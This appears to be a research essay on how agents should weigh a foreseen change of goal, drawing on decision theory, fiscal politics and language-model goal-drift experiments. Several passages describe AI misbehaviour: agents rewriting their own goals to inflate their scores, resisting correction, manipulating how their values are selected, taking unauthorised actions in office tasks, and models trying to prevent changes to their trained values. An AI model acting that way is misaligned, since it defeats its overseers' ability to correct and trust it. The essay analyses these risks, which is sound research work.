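The knife case is harder. If the rewired self wanted to murder intensely enough, giving its utilities almost any weight would lead the student to buy the knives. Pettigrew's framework allows a weight of zero, so it doesn't force this conclusion. But somebody has to decide that the murderous self gets zero and the paperclip-loving self gets a fifth. If the present self decides this according to what it cares about now, Pettigrew's agent is hard to distinguish from MacIntosh's person who happens to want some of their later desires satisfied.

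### Three ways to value the future

Pettigrew worried that Aneri would have to adopt any values that were easier to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues describe an extreme case, a hedonistic agent that installs the easiest possible goal if it can. It is one of their three kinds of agent, which differ in how they value an action. Let u(t) be the agent's goal at step t and π its current policy. The action installs the goal u(t+1) and the policy π′. The discount factor γ is below 1, and V is the value of everything that follows.

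| Agent | Value of an action | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u(t+1) + γ · V(π)], where V uses the goal in force at each later step | cares only about surviving to enjoy its score |
| Ignorant | E[u(t) + γ · Vₜ(π)], where Vₜ uses the present goal throughout | damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | E[u(t) + γ · Vₜ(π′)], where Vₜ uses the present goal throughout | resists correction |

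The first line is step 2 as a formula. The other two differ only in which policy the agent expects to follow.

Theorem 14 is about the hedonistic agent. Each step's score lies between 0 and 1, so the discounted total can't exceed

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is 10 if γ is 0.9. An agent that always installs the goal "everything scores 1" reaches this limit exactly. No other policy can do better, so installing that goal is optimal. The theorem holds whatever the agent does in the outside world, because its actions there no longer affect its score.

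Suppose the workshop agent's score for each day after the switch is the number of paperclips it makes divided by 5. With six machines in place on day 7, it scores 3.3 out of a possible 4. If it could instead choose its next goal on day 6, it could pick one that it would meet every day whatever it did, and score 4 without owning a machine.

The student in the older thread reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. If the universe is going to fill up with smiley faces instead of paperclips, it seemed best to make the paperclip maximiser, and everyone else, love smiley faces. The student felt this was wrong but couldn't find the error.

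The theorem is a strong objection to step 2 as a general account of intelligence, but it doesn't refute the answer "now", since the cup agent can't choose its new goal. With the switch fixed from outside, the hedonistic formula adds up cups before the switch and paperclips afterwards, with weights that stay in the same proportions as time passes, so the agent simply has a dated goal. (In the formula, each step's result counts by the *next* goal, which moves the change one day earlier than in the workshop.)

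The theorem also doesn't refute Nagel, even for an agent that can edit itself. The hedonistic agent gains from its new goal because any satisfied desire counts, whatever the desire is for. Nagel denies that a desire gives a reason merely because somebody has it, so he can say that the agent with the trivial goal has gained nothing. But then he can't argue that the agent should prepare for paperclips merely because it will want them.

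### Does the puzzle refute the orthogonality thesis?

One commenter on *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* thought the puzzle assumed Bostrom's orthogonality thesis from the start. If you can give an AI any final goal, however smart it is, "that's orthogonality right there." The author replied that the agent must also *follow* the goal, and that following a goal blindly isn't intelligent.

He argues that an agent that knows its goal may change isn't really intelligent if it ignores that fact, and isn't really aligned with its goal if it takes the fact into account. But an agent can take a fact into account without adopting a new aim. The foresighted cup agent correctly predicts the switch and builds fewer machines because of it, but it uses everything it knows about its later goal to make cups.

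The dated-goal agent doesn't help the author either, since it is just another example of an intelligent agent with an odd goal.

To refute Bostrom's thesis, Nagel would have to show that a sufficiently intelligent agent can't judge the future by its present goal alone. He might be right that an agent that does so ignores reasons it has, but Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, not responsiveness to reasons. Bostrom discusses one of Parfit's examples, a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but Bostrom replied that a being with such a preference could still be extremely good at getting what it wants.

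One could define intelligence to include giving proper weight to one's later goals. The present-goal agent would then not count as intelligent, but it would make just as many cups, so anyone worried about what a powerful cup maker might do would have the same reason to worry.

Theorem 14 comes closer to a conflict between ability and goals than the puzzle does. A hedonistic agent that is clever enough to find its own settings will give up a goal such as cups or paperclips if it can choose one that everything satisfies. So greater ability can make most goals unstable for agents that judge the future as the author recommends. This problem comes from one way of valuing the future, and a designer can avoid it by building a realistic agent, which has no reason to swap cups for an easier goal.

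## What if the agent knows the date but not the new goal?

Suppose the agent knows that its goal will change after day 6, but won't learn until day 7 whether it will want paperclips or spoons. It already gives weight to the new goal, so an item of the right kind made after the switch is worth w cups, whichever kind that turns out to be.

The workshop's general machines make half an item a day of anything. The agent can now also spend a day building a special machine, which makes 0.8 of one product a day and nothing of any other. If p is the probability that the new goal will be paperclips, a paperclip machine makes 0.8p useful items a day on average after the switch. A general machine always makes 0.5, so the special one is better if

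0.8p > 0.5, or equivalently p > 0.625.

If paperclips and spoons are equally likely, the agent should build general machines. Building one special machine of each kind would be worse, because the pair makes 0.8 useful items a day whichever goal the agent gets, while two general machines make 1.

This threshold applies to day 6, when a new machine has no time left to make cups. A general machine built earlier also makes cups until the switch, which weakens the case for a paperclip machine. With w = 1, the paperclip machine is better only if p is above about 0.78 on day 5 or 0.94 on day 4. On days 1 to 3, the general machine is better even if the agent is certain that it will want paperclips.

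### Kreps's theory of flexibility

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one of them later. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, explain the idea with the example of somebody who has to choose the menu today for a dinner several months away.

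If a diner knew what she would want that night, a menu would be exactly as good for her as the best dish on it. A menu with fish and steak would then be no better for her than the one she wanted, offered alone. If she strictly prefers the longer menu to either dish by itself, she is acting as if she doesn't know what she will want.

Kreps assumes that a menu is never worse than a shorter one contained in it. With this and some other mild conditions, he proves that she chooses as if the value of a menu x were

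V(x) = Σ max U(b,s),

where the maximum is over the dishes b on the menu and the sum is over a set of states s. Each state is a taste she might turn out to have. For each one, she finds the dish that would suit her best, and then she adds up the scores. One consequence is that if adding fish to a menu gains her nothing, adding fish to a longer version of that menu gains her nothing either.

In the workshop, each machine gives the agent a menu of what it can make after the switch. A general machine built on day 6 can make either 2 paperclips or 2 spoons, while a paperclip machine can make 3.2 paperclips but no spoons. If U includes the probability of each goal and w is 1, the general machine scores 2p + 2 · (1 − p) = 2 and the paperclip machine scores 3.2p. The scores are equal at p = 0.625, as before.

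The formula fits her choices, but it doesn't establish which tastes she has in mind. Dekel and his coauthors give an example of a person who always prefers a longer menu. Either of these sets of three possible tastes would explain her choices:

| Dish | Scores in the first set | Scores in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Steak | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Pasta | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

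In both sets, every two-dish menu scores 5 and the full menu scores 6. A single dish scores 4 in the first set and 3 in the second, so the menus rank in the same order in both.

Dekel and colleagues solve this by letting menus include lotteries. For example, a menu might have two options, fish or a coin toss between steak and pasta. Adding a third option, a coin toss between fish and steak, leaves the menu's score at 5 under the first set of tastes but raises it from 4.5 to 5 under the second. They prove that menus of this kind reveal an essentially unique set of possible tastes, provided that each taste ranks lotteries by expected utility.

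An observer still can't infer the probabilities from her choice of menu alone, because a taste that is twice as likely but half as strong contributes the same amount to the sum. Ahn and Sarver show that an observer who also sees her later choices can separate a taste's probability from its strength.

Dekel and colleagues also drop the assumption that adding options never makes a menu worse, because someone may want fewer options to avoid temptation or to commit herself for strategic reasons. Similarly, a foresighted present-goal agent would rather leave its later self a workshop that can make only cups.

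### An agent waiting for its goal

Armstrong's resource-gathering agent goes further than the cup agent, in that it has no particular aim yet and will receive one at a future date. In the simplest version, a signal from a distant galaxy will determine whether its goal is to maximize or minimize the number of paperclips, with equal probability.

A paperclip made today will count as +1 or −1, so on average it is worth nothing. But a tool that can either make two paperclips or melt down two is worth 2 under both goals. The agent therefore has no reason to make paperclips yet, and a good reason to build the tool.

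The general version allows many possible goals, on the condition that every utility function u is exactly as likely as its opposite, −u. The average score of any fixed outcome is then zero, because u and −u cancel. They no longer cancel if the agent can choose an outcome after it learns its goal. With a choice between outcomes a and b, its average score is

Σ P(u) · max(u(a), u(b)) = ½ · Σ P(u) · |u(a) − u(b)|,

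where P(u) is the probability of receiving the goal u. This is positive if any goal that the agent might receive distinguishes a from b. The left side is Kreps's formula for an agent that gives every single-dish menu a value of zero.

The agent still prefers some goals to others. Suppose there are 5 paperclips in the world, and the agent could either make 20 more or melt them all. It would score 25 if it received the goal of having many, but at most 0 if it received the opposite goal. It would therefore try to influence the decision if it could, which is why Armstrong makes the decision depend on something the agent can't affect. Armstrong argued in his 2015 paper that agents that learn their values later can have a motive to manipulate how those values are selected.

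The resources the agent gathers also depend on the list of possible goals. If all the goals concern paperclips, it would do almost anything to become president of a committee that decides how many paperclips there should be, but it wouldn't care about the equivalent post for staples. A wider range of goals would lead it to gather more general resources, though its choices would still depend on how probable each goal is.

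Armstrong suggested combining this design with an ordinary goal. An agent that wants cups now and will get an unknown goal later would maximise cups plus C times what a resource gatherer maximises, where C has the same function as w. He gives each possible goal and its opposite equal weight so that the agent doesn't pursue any later goal too soon.

This makes the agent ignore some of what it knows. Suppose it is certain it will want many paperclips, and general machines can both make and melt paperclips. It must still use p = 1/2 and prepare as if it might want few. So on day 6 it builds a general machine, which makes 2 paperclips, instead of a special one, which would have made 3.2.

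### Is power the one rational aim?

*Alignment is not intelligent*, by the writer of the cup puzzle, argues that an intelligence with no goal should prepare for as many goals as possible, because it might have one later. He calls this "basically power seeking". He thinks the same applies to an agent that already has a goal, because it can't be certain that the goal will last. Elsewhere he told Mercator that seeking power is the only objective final goal.

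*Terminal goal vs Intelligence* supports this with a parable. Wise men disagree about which of five alternatives is best. A simple man points out that they may find out later, so they should choose the alternative that leaves the most freedom to change the decision. This is sensible advice, but the goal in the story never changes. Everyone wants the best alternative throughout and expects to learn which one it is, so keeping their options open serves the goal they already have.

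The same is true of his traveller, who wants a good trip throughout. The traveller accepts free checked baggage without needing it and picks up small objects that might prove useful. A cup agent might likewise keep an unfamiliar tool in case it helps with cups. The switch is different because it replaces the goal instead of teaching the agent more about how to achieve it.

A present-goal agent gives the new goal no weight, so it acts the same whether or not it knows what that goal will be. Suppose it can build special cup machines. If it is foresighted and expects to make no cups after day 6, it builds these machines on days 1 to 4 and makes 13.2 cups, compared with 9 if it had only general machines. Its later self is left with four machines that can make neither paperclips nor spoons.

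One commenter raised a case much like the student's knives, in which a kind person has a 1% risk of turning into a violent psychopath. The author replied that he would try to stop himself, but would also order torture equipment in case he failed. Intelligence doesn't seem to require this, and a 1% chance of wanting something terrible isn't by itself a reason to prepare for it.

Claude raised a similar difficulty in the same thread, asking why an intelligence without goals would care about its future preferences. The author answered that it would care because it is uncertain about the future. But being uncertain about what might happen doesn't by itself make an agent care. Armstrong's agent gathers resources because its designer built it to score outcomes by whichever goal it will receive.

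If an agent does care about its unknown later goal, the author has a better case. Long objected that the new goal could just as easily be to have few paperclips as to have many. That uncertainty removes the agent's reason to build a paperclip factory, but not its reason to build tools that would serve either goal.

It can be hard to tell which option gives an agent more power, though. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with a randomly chosen goal is more likely to take it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and always rank higher the one such an agent is more likely to choose.

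One of his examples works well with paperclips and spoons:

| Option | Chance of paperclips | Chance of spoons | Chance of neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| B, first choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| B, second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Only option B allows a further choice. Even so, a random goal is equally likely to favour either option, because an agent that prefers paperclips takes A and one that prefers spoons takes B.

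Tarsney's agents know their own goals and expect to keep them, but some agents must choose between A and B before they learn their goal. If the two goals are equally likely, such an agent gets the right product with probability 5/12 from A and 1/2 from B, so it should take B. An agent's uncertainty about its own later goal can therefore be a better reason to keep options open than an observer's uncertainty about somebody else's goal.

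This still doesn't make power the only rational aim. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help agents with many goals from the claim that they will pursue it, let alone without limit. Money, for example, would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

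An agent without such scruples still has to give something up to prepare. With w = 1/4 and only general machines, the workshop agent builds for four days and makes cups by hand on days 5 and 6, whether or not it knows what it will want next. If preparation were its only aim, it would build on all six days, and if its goal could always change again, it would keep building after the switch and never use its machines for anything else.

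### Preparing for tasks that nobody has set yet

Designers of AI systems face a version of this problem when an agent finishes one task and may get another in the same place. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) used possible later tasks to discourage an agent from doing unnecessary damage. For example, an agent that breaks a vase while carrying a box can't put flowers in the vase later.

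Their method adds a reward based on

β · Σ F(i) · E[γ^N(i)],

where F(i) is the probability of future task i, N(i) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from its present position, and γ is a number slightly below 1. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter. Krakovna and colleagues treated every possible state of the world as an equally likely future task, and chose the largest β that still let the agent do its current one.

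This created a new problem, which they call interference. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it, because no future task can involve the dish once it has been eaten.

To prevent this, they compare the agent's position with where it would be if it had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. If nothing happens by chance, the agent's credit for a task depends on whichever position is further from completing it. If the customer would have eaten the sushi under the default policy, the agent gains nothing by saving it.

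They tested the method in small grid worlds. The table gives the average number of interferences per run for the sushi test and of side effects for the others:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no default | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

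Rewarding the ability to return to the start fails if the task itself makes returning impossible. The agent loses that reward whatever it does, so it has no reason to avoid further damage. The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. A neural-network approximation could handle them, but the agent using it still caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

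The default policy also removes the reward for preparing. Suppose a new machine cuts a future task from ten steps to five. The agent gets no extra credit for building it, because the task would have taken ten steps under the default policy. The corrected agent would maintain a workshop's existing machines but wouldn't build new ones for an unknown later goal.

Most later work still focuses on preventing harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a related method, attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that greatly change an agent's ability to pursue other goals. It adjusts the penalty's strength during use and gives formal guarantees about how often violations occur. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that both the future-task method and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options, and applies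 similar reasoning to harm done to others.

Current agents still often cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of 2,211 runs, the agent took an unauthorised action, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% for tasks with ambiguous instructions. This benchmark measures whether agents exceed their authority, so it doesn't show how well they preserve options for later tasks.

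Research on household robots comes closer to the cup agent's problem. In *Anticipatory Planning*, Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023) had a robot finish each task in the way that minimized the effort of that task plus the expected effort of the next one. For example, a robot clearing a table might put a dirty plate in the sink instead of on a nearby desk, because somebody may soon ask it to clean the plate. In a simulated world of blocks, this reduced total effort by 5%. When the robot could also rearrange the blocks before receiving a task, the reduction was 11%, although the planner doesn't count the effort of rearranging.

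The robot had an advantage over the cup agent because it had trained on the same kinds of tasks it would later receive. *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (2024) extends the approach to larger simulated homes, again with a known distribution of tasks. An agent with no idea what its next goal might be would first have to decide which goals to prepare for and how likely each one is.

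## What do governments, people and AI systems do before a known change of goal?

A government that expects to lose an election resembles the cup agent more than a household robot does, because the robot serves the same owners before and after its next task arrives. Until a known date the government controls taxes, borrowing and public building, and afterwards its opponents will use whatever it leaves for aims it doesn't share. The government's own aims don't change, but this hardly affects the calculation, because a foresighted present-goal agent also treats its later self as a separate player with different aims.

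### Two theories of borrowing before a defeat

Alesina and Tabellini (1987), in *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy*, model two parties that dislike taxes equally but disagree about what the government should buy. One wants to spend only on defence, say, and the other only on welfare. A government can't dictate its successor's taxes or spending, but its successor has to honour the debt it inherits.

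Suppose there are two terms of office and no debt at the start. The party in power chooses the debt b that maximises

R(0, b) + δ · [P · R(b, 0) + (1 − P) · N(b, 0)].

P is the party's chance of re-election and δ is a discount factor. R is the party's satisfaction with a term in office and N is its satisfaction with a term out of office, and both depend on the debt at the start and end of that term. R(b, 0) falls as the inherited debt b rises, because repayment leaves less for the party's favourite good. N(b, 0) rises with b, because the citizens who hold the debt are wealthier and the cuts fall on a good the party doesn't want. Alesina and Tabellini prove that a party borrows more when it is less likely to be in office next term.

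A simpler version gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let revenue be 10 in each term, let loans carry no interest, and let the party care only about the logarithm of spending on its own good. It then maximises

ln(10 + b) + P · ln(10 − b), which gives b = 10 · (1 − P)/(1 + P).

A party borrows nothing if it is certain to stay, 3.3 if it has an even chance of staying, and the full 10 if it is certain to leave. The foresighted cup agent has the same motive for making cups by hand on days 5 and 6.

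Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, consider a right-wing government that wants low spending and knows that a left-wing government that wants higher spending will replace it. If it cuts taxes now and borrows, its successor will have to repay the debt. Because high taxes damage the economy, the successor will raise taxes to cover only part of the repayment and cut its spending to cover the rest. But low taxes followed by high taxes do more damage than steady ones, so the right-wing government will borrow for this purpose only if it wants lower spending strongly enough to accept the extra damage. Persson and Svensson call such a government stubborn.

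For example, suppose each government loses the square of each year's taxes, plus the square of the gap between spending and its target. The right-wing target is 4 and the left-wing target is 20. The right-wing government is the stubborn one, so it counts the squared gap three times.

- If the right-wing government stayed in power for two years, it would tax and spend 3 each year.
- A left-wing successor with no debt would tax and spend 10.
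- If the right-wing government knows that it will lose power after the first year, it collects no taxes, borrows 4 and spends 4. Its successor then collects 12, repays 4 and spends 8.

The 8 lies between the 3 and the 10, in line with Persson and Svensson's general result. If the right-wing government counted the gap only once, as its successor does, it would borrow nothing.

A stubborn left-wing government has the opposite incentive. It raises taxes and pays off debt so that its right-wing successor can afford to spend more. Both theories therefore predict that a right-wing government will borrow more before a likely defeat, but their predictions for a left-wing government differ.

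### The Swedish municipalities

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, Pettersson Lidbom (2000) used this disagreement to test the theories. His article, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2001, covers 277 Swedish municipalities from 1974 to 1994. The municipalities all held elections at the same time every three years, could legally borrow, and had parties that are easy to place on the left or right. He excluded terms of office in which neither side had a majority, which left about 1,630.

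There was no record of how likely each government thought its defeat was, so Pettersson Lidbom first used the election result as a substitute, with 1 for a government that lost power and 0 for one that kept it. This measure is crude because a government that lost may have expected to win, and such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is. He therefore also estimated the chance of defeat from how often power changed hands in each municipality over the whole period. Power never changed hands in 117 municipalities and changed hands at least three times in 90.

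He then compared debt per resident, allowing for the debt each government had inherited, the year, and the municipality's income, population, density and age structure. These are the estimated differences between a government that is certain to lose and one that is certain to stay, in kronor at 1991 prices:

| Measure of expected defeat | Right-wing governments | Left-wing governments |
|---|---|---|
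| Actual election result | +577 | −1,375 |
| Chance estimated from past and later changes of power | +1,654 | −1,279 |

The average debt was 11,209 kronor per resident, so the second row means about 15% more debt under the right and 11% less under the left. This fits Persson and Svensson's theory and contradicts Alesina and Tabellini's, which predicts more debt under both. Most governments face smaller changes in their chance of defeat. If a right-wing government's chance rose from 20% to 40%, its debt would be about 3% higher by this estimate.

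The main weakness is that the second measure relies on differences between municipalities, so Pettersson-Lidbom couldn't remove every lasting difference between them from the comparison of debts. Some unmeasured feature of a municipality might both encourage borrowing and make its elections close. But to explain the results, that feature would have to be associated with more debt under right-wing governments and less under left-wing ones, which seems unlikely.

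He also reports a related analysis that compares each municipality with itself over time. Debt rose around elections by 6.0% under right-wing governments that went on to win and by about 12% under those that lost. Under left-wing governments, it rose by 7.2% before a win and by only 1.5% before a defeat. The parties also wanted different levels of spending. When power passed from left to right, spending fell by about 1.6% at once and by about 12% in the long run.

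In the numerical example, however, only the more stubborn government behaves as Persson and Svensson describe. A left-wing government that counted its gap once and expected a successor that counted its own three times would borrow about 3.1 instead of saving. The example would produce both halves of the Swedish result only if the left were the more stubborn side in some municipalities and the right were in others.

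### Later and conflicting tests

In *Strategic use of debt in Flemish municipalities*, Goeminne and Smolders (2009) studied 294 municipalities over four elections from 1982 to 2000. They estimated each government's chance of defeat from factors that influence voting. They found the pattern that Persson and Svensson predict, but only under left-wing governments.

Their review of earlier work gives little support to either theory. Besides the Swedish study, they found one that supported Persson and Svensson, on the United Kingdom from 1956 to 1996, and two that supported Alesina and Tabellini. Four others, on groups of rich countries, the United States and Flanders, found no reliable effect. In the one covering 21 countries, left-wing governments increased their deficits as the risk of replacement rose and right-wing governments reduced them, the reverse of the Swedish pattern.

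There is a theory for that result as well. Goeminne and Smolders explain that a left-wing government might run a deficit to leave society poorer, so that its right-wing successor has to redistribute more income. If either a positive or a negative effect can count as strategic behaviour, finding one of them supports the general idea less than it first appears to.

The studies may disagree partly because nearly every one estimates the chance of defeat differently. Countries also differ in ways unrelated to elections, so municipalities within one country are easier to compare. The Flemish results suggest that coalition governments are especially likely to use debt strategically. But *Electoral Budget Cycles and Strategic Use of Debt*, on Swiss municipalities, argues that coalitions weaken the incentive, because a party that governs with others gains and loses less when the majority changes.

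A party that loses office may also return, and will then inherit some of its own debt. A government can also use its budget to try to win the election, much as the cup agent can use labour to cancel the switch. Extra borrowing before a close election could therefore be an attempt to win or a preparation for losing. The Swedish comparison of winners and losers helps a little to separate the two, because a shared wish to please voters wouldn't explain why the right borrowed more before a defeat and the left borrowed less.

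### Building for a successor

Public investment is a closer analogy for AI systems than debt is. Fiva and Natvik (2013) present two opposing theories about it in *Do Re-election Probabilities Influence Public Investment?*

According to the first paper, a government that likes schools should build more of them when it expects to lose power, because the schools will still be there under its successor. The second paper points out that a school needs teachers. If the next government won't pay for them, the building is worth much less to the party that built it, so a government should build fewer schools when it expects to lose.

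Both cases can occur in the workshop. If a machine can make only cups and keeps running after the switch without any help, it works like a lock, and a foresighted present-goal agent would build one on each of the first six days. But if the machine needs someone to bring it clay, the later self will leave it idle. The agent then builds only on days 1 to 3, as it does with machines that its later self can convert.

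Fiva and Natvik tested the theories on 28 years of data from Norwegian local governments. Norway holds local elections every four years and a national election halfway through each local term. Like a very large opinion poll, the national vote shows how support for the parties is moving in each municipality without changing the local council. They used the swing in the rest of the county to avoid counting popularity that a council had earned through its own investments.

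Governments invested more when they became more likely to be re-elected. Right-wing governments raised total investment, and left-wing governments raised investment in child care, which they tend to favour more than their opponents do. Day-to-day spending didn't change. These results fit the theory about teachers better than the one about schools as locks.

The estimate relies on the assumption that a swing in the rest of the county affects a council's investment only through its chances of re-election. The evidence on which projects governments favour is also less clear for right-wing governments than for left-wing ones. Still, the general result fits the expected behaviour of a foresighted present-goal agent, which builds three machines before the switch instead of the six it would build if no switch were coming.

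### People whose tastes will change

People often know roughly when their tastes will change. A shopper in July knows that she will want a warmer coat in January, and someone who has just eaten knows that he will be hungry by evening. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, proposed that people foresee such changes but underestimate their size. They called this projection bias. If s′ is a person's present state and s the state she will be in later, she predicts that her later satisfaction from consuming c will be

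(1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′).

With α = 0 she correctly predicts how she will feel, and with α = 1 she assumes that she will feel exactly as she does now. With values in between, she foresees part of the change.

A cup agent with this bias would expect its later self to value a cup at α and a paperclip at 1 − α. Since the machines make either product at the same rate, it would expect that self to make only paperclips if α is below 1/2 and only cups if α is above 1/2. Its building schedule would be right until α reached 1/2, then jump to that of an agent that doesn't foresee the change. People's choices are rarely so all-or-nothing, and even a mild bias might lead a hungry person to buy too much food.

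In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) looked for the bias in mail-order records of orders and returns for cold-weather clothing and equipment. One cold day shouldn't affect how a customer judges a coat that she will wear for years. But if she projects today's cold onto the future, she will sometimes order a coat that she doesn't want once the weather is milder, and send it back. They estimated that when the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower, the probability of a return was 3.95% higher. The effect is small, but it comes from ordinary purchases that customers made with their own money.

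Other people foresee a change and try to protect themselves from it. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered a savings account with restricted withdrawals. Customers chose a date or a target amount, and normally couldn't withdraw their money until they reached it. The account paid no extra interest, so the main reason to choose it was the restriction.

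The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former customers and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Of these, 202 (28.4%) opened one. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open one, which suggests that some customers knew about their own inconsistency. After a year, average savings in the group offered the account, including people who turned it down, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

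The take-up rate doesn't measure how many people are foresighted. Someone may refuse the account because she has no trouble saving, or because she might need the money for a doctor.

In both studies, people keep much of what they care about. The catalogue customer wants to be comfortable in every season but misjudges what that will take. The saver wants the money for school fees or a house before and after the temptation to spend it, so she may well be glad later that it was locked away. The cup agent's later self, however, never wants cups again, so it has no reason to be glad that its machines are locked.

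### Language-model agents with two goals

Researchers have given language models one goal and then another, but mainly to see how well the models follow the second. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model that its main goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies the fund held, but that it first had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to sell the fund's high-emission stocks and buy low-emission ones.

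These instructions amount to a dated goal, except that an event sets the date. The simulation fixed the step at which the fund would reach the required size, but the model had to detect this itself.

The experiment measured two kinds of failure after the switch: buying the wrong stocks and keeping the old ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted towards buying the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, though it sometimes kept a few old ones. GPT-4o mini failed substantially after only 16 steps. All the models did worse after a longer first phase and were generally worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

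To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the models' own earlier replies with meaningless sentences. The more of these sentences there were, the worse the models did afterwards, which suggests that models tend to imitate their own earlier behaviour. Putting more text between the instructions and the switch had much less effect. The evidence for imitation is only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

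The experiment can't show whether the models prepared for the switch. Arike and colleagues didn't score the first phase, and they used prompts and repeated sampling to ensure that each model finished that phase with more than 95% of its portfolio in profit-making stocks. If a model had started buying low-emission stocks early, this procedure would have removed the evidence.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and reversed the order of the two goals. Most models now recognised when to change goals, though many still followed the new one imperfectly. The researchers then had each model take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been managing badly. After a first phase of 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones.

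In another test, the same model managed the fund throughout, but after 15 steps its instructions changed without warning from profit to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models reliably adopted the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one, while the version of Claude that reasons before it answers usually switched. All these models now have successors, so the differences between companies may be out of date.

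More commonly, the goal changes because users revise their requests. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) contains 315 customer-service tasks of this kind in banking, retail and air travel. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 125 tasks, including programming, mathematics and database queries. A simulated user added requirements, replaced some and withdrew others before asking for the answer. The models completely solved 58% to 64% of the tasks when they received the final request in a single message, but only 18% to 26% in the hardest version of the changing conversation.

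The length of the conversation explains little of this. On the same tasks, the average score was 0.778 for a single message and 0.734 for a long conversation in which the request stayed the same, but 0.469 when the request changed in a conversation of the same length. Zhang and colleagues also built a tool that keeps a current list of what the user wants. In one test, it raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467. Giving the model a perfect list raised the score to 0.549, so losing track of the request was only part of the problem. Arguably, the model's goal never changed in these conversations, because it was always supposed to do what the user wanted.

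A few experiments concern changes to a model's trained values instead of its instructions. Arike and colleagues note that models have sometimes tried to prevent such changes without being prompted to.

None of these trading or conversation experiments combined a known date, a sacrifice required to prepare, and a record of what the model did beforehand. The three chatbots' answers to the cup puzzle are only anecdotal. They predicted what an imaginary agent would do, which may have little to do with how the chatbots would act if their own instructions were due to change.
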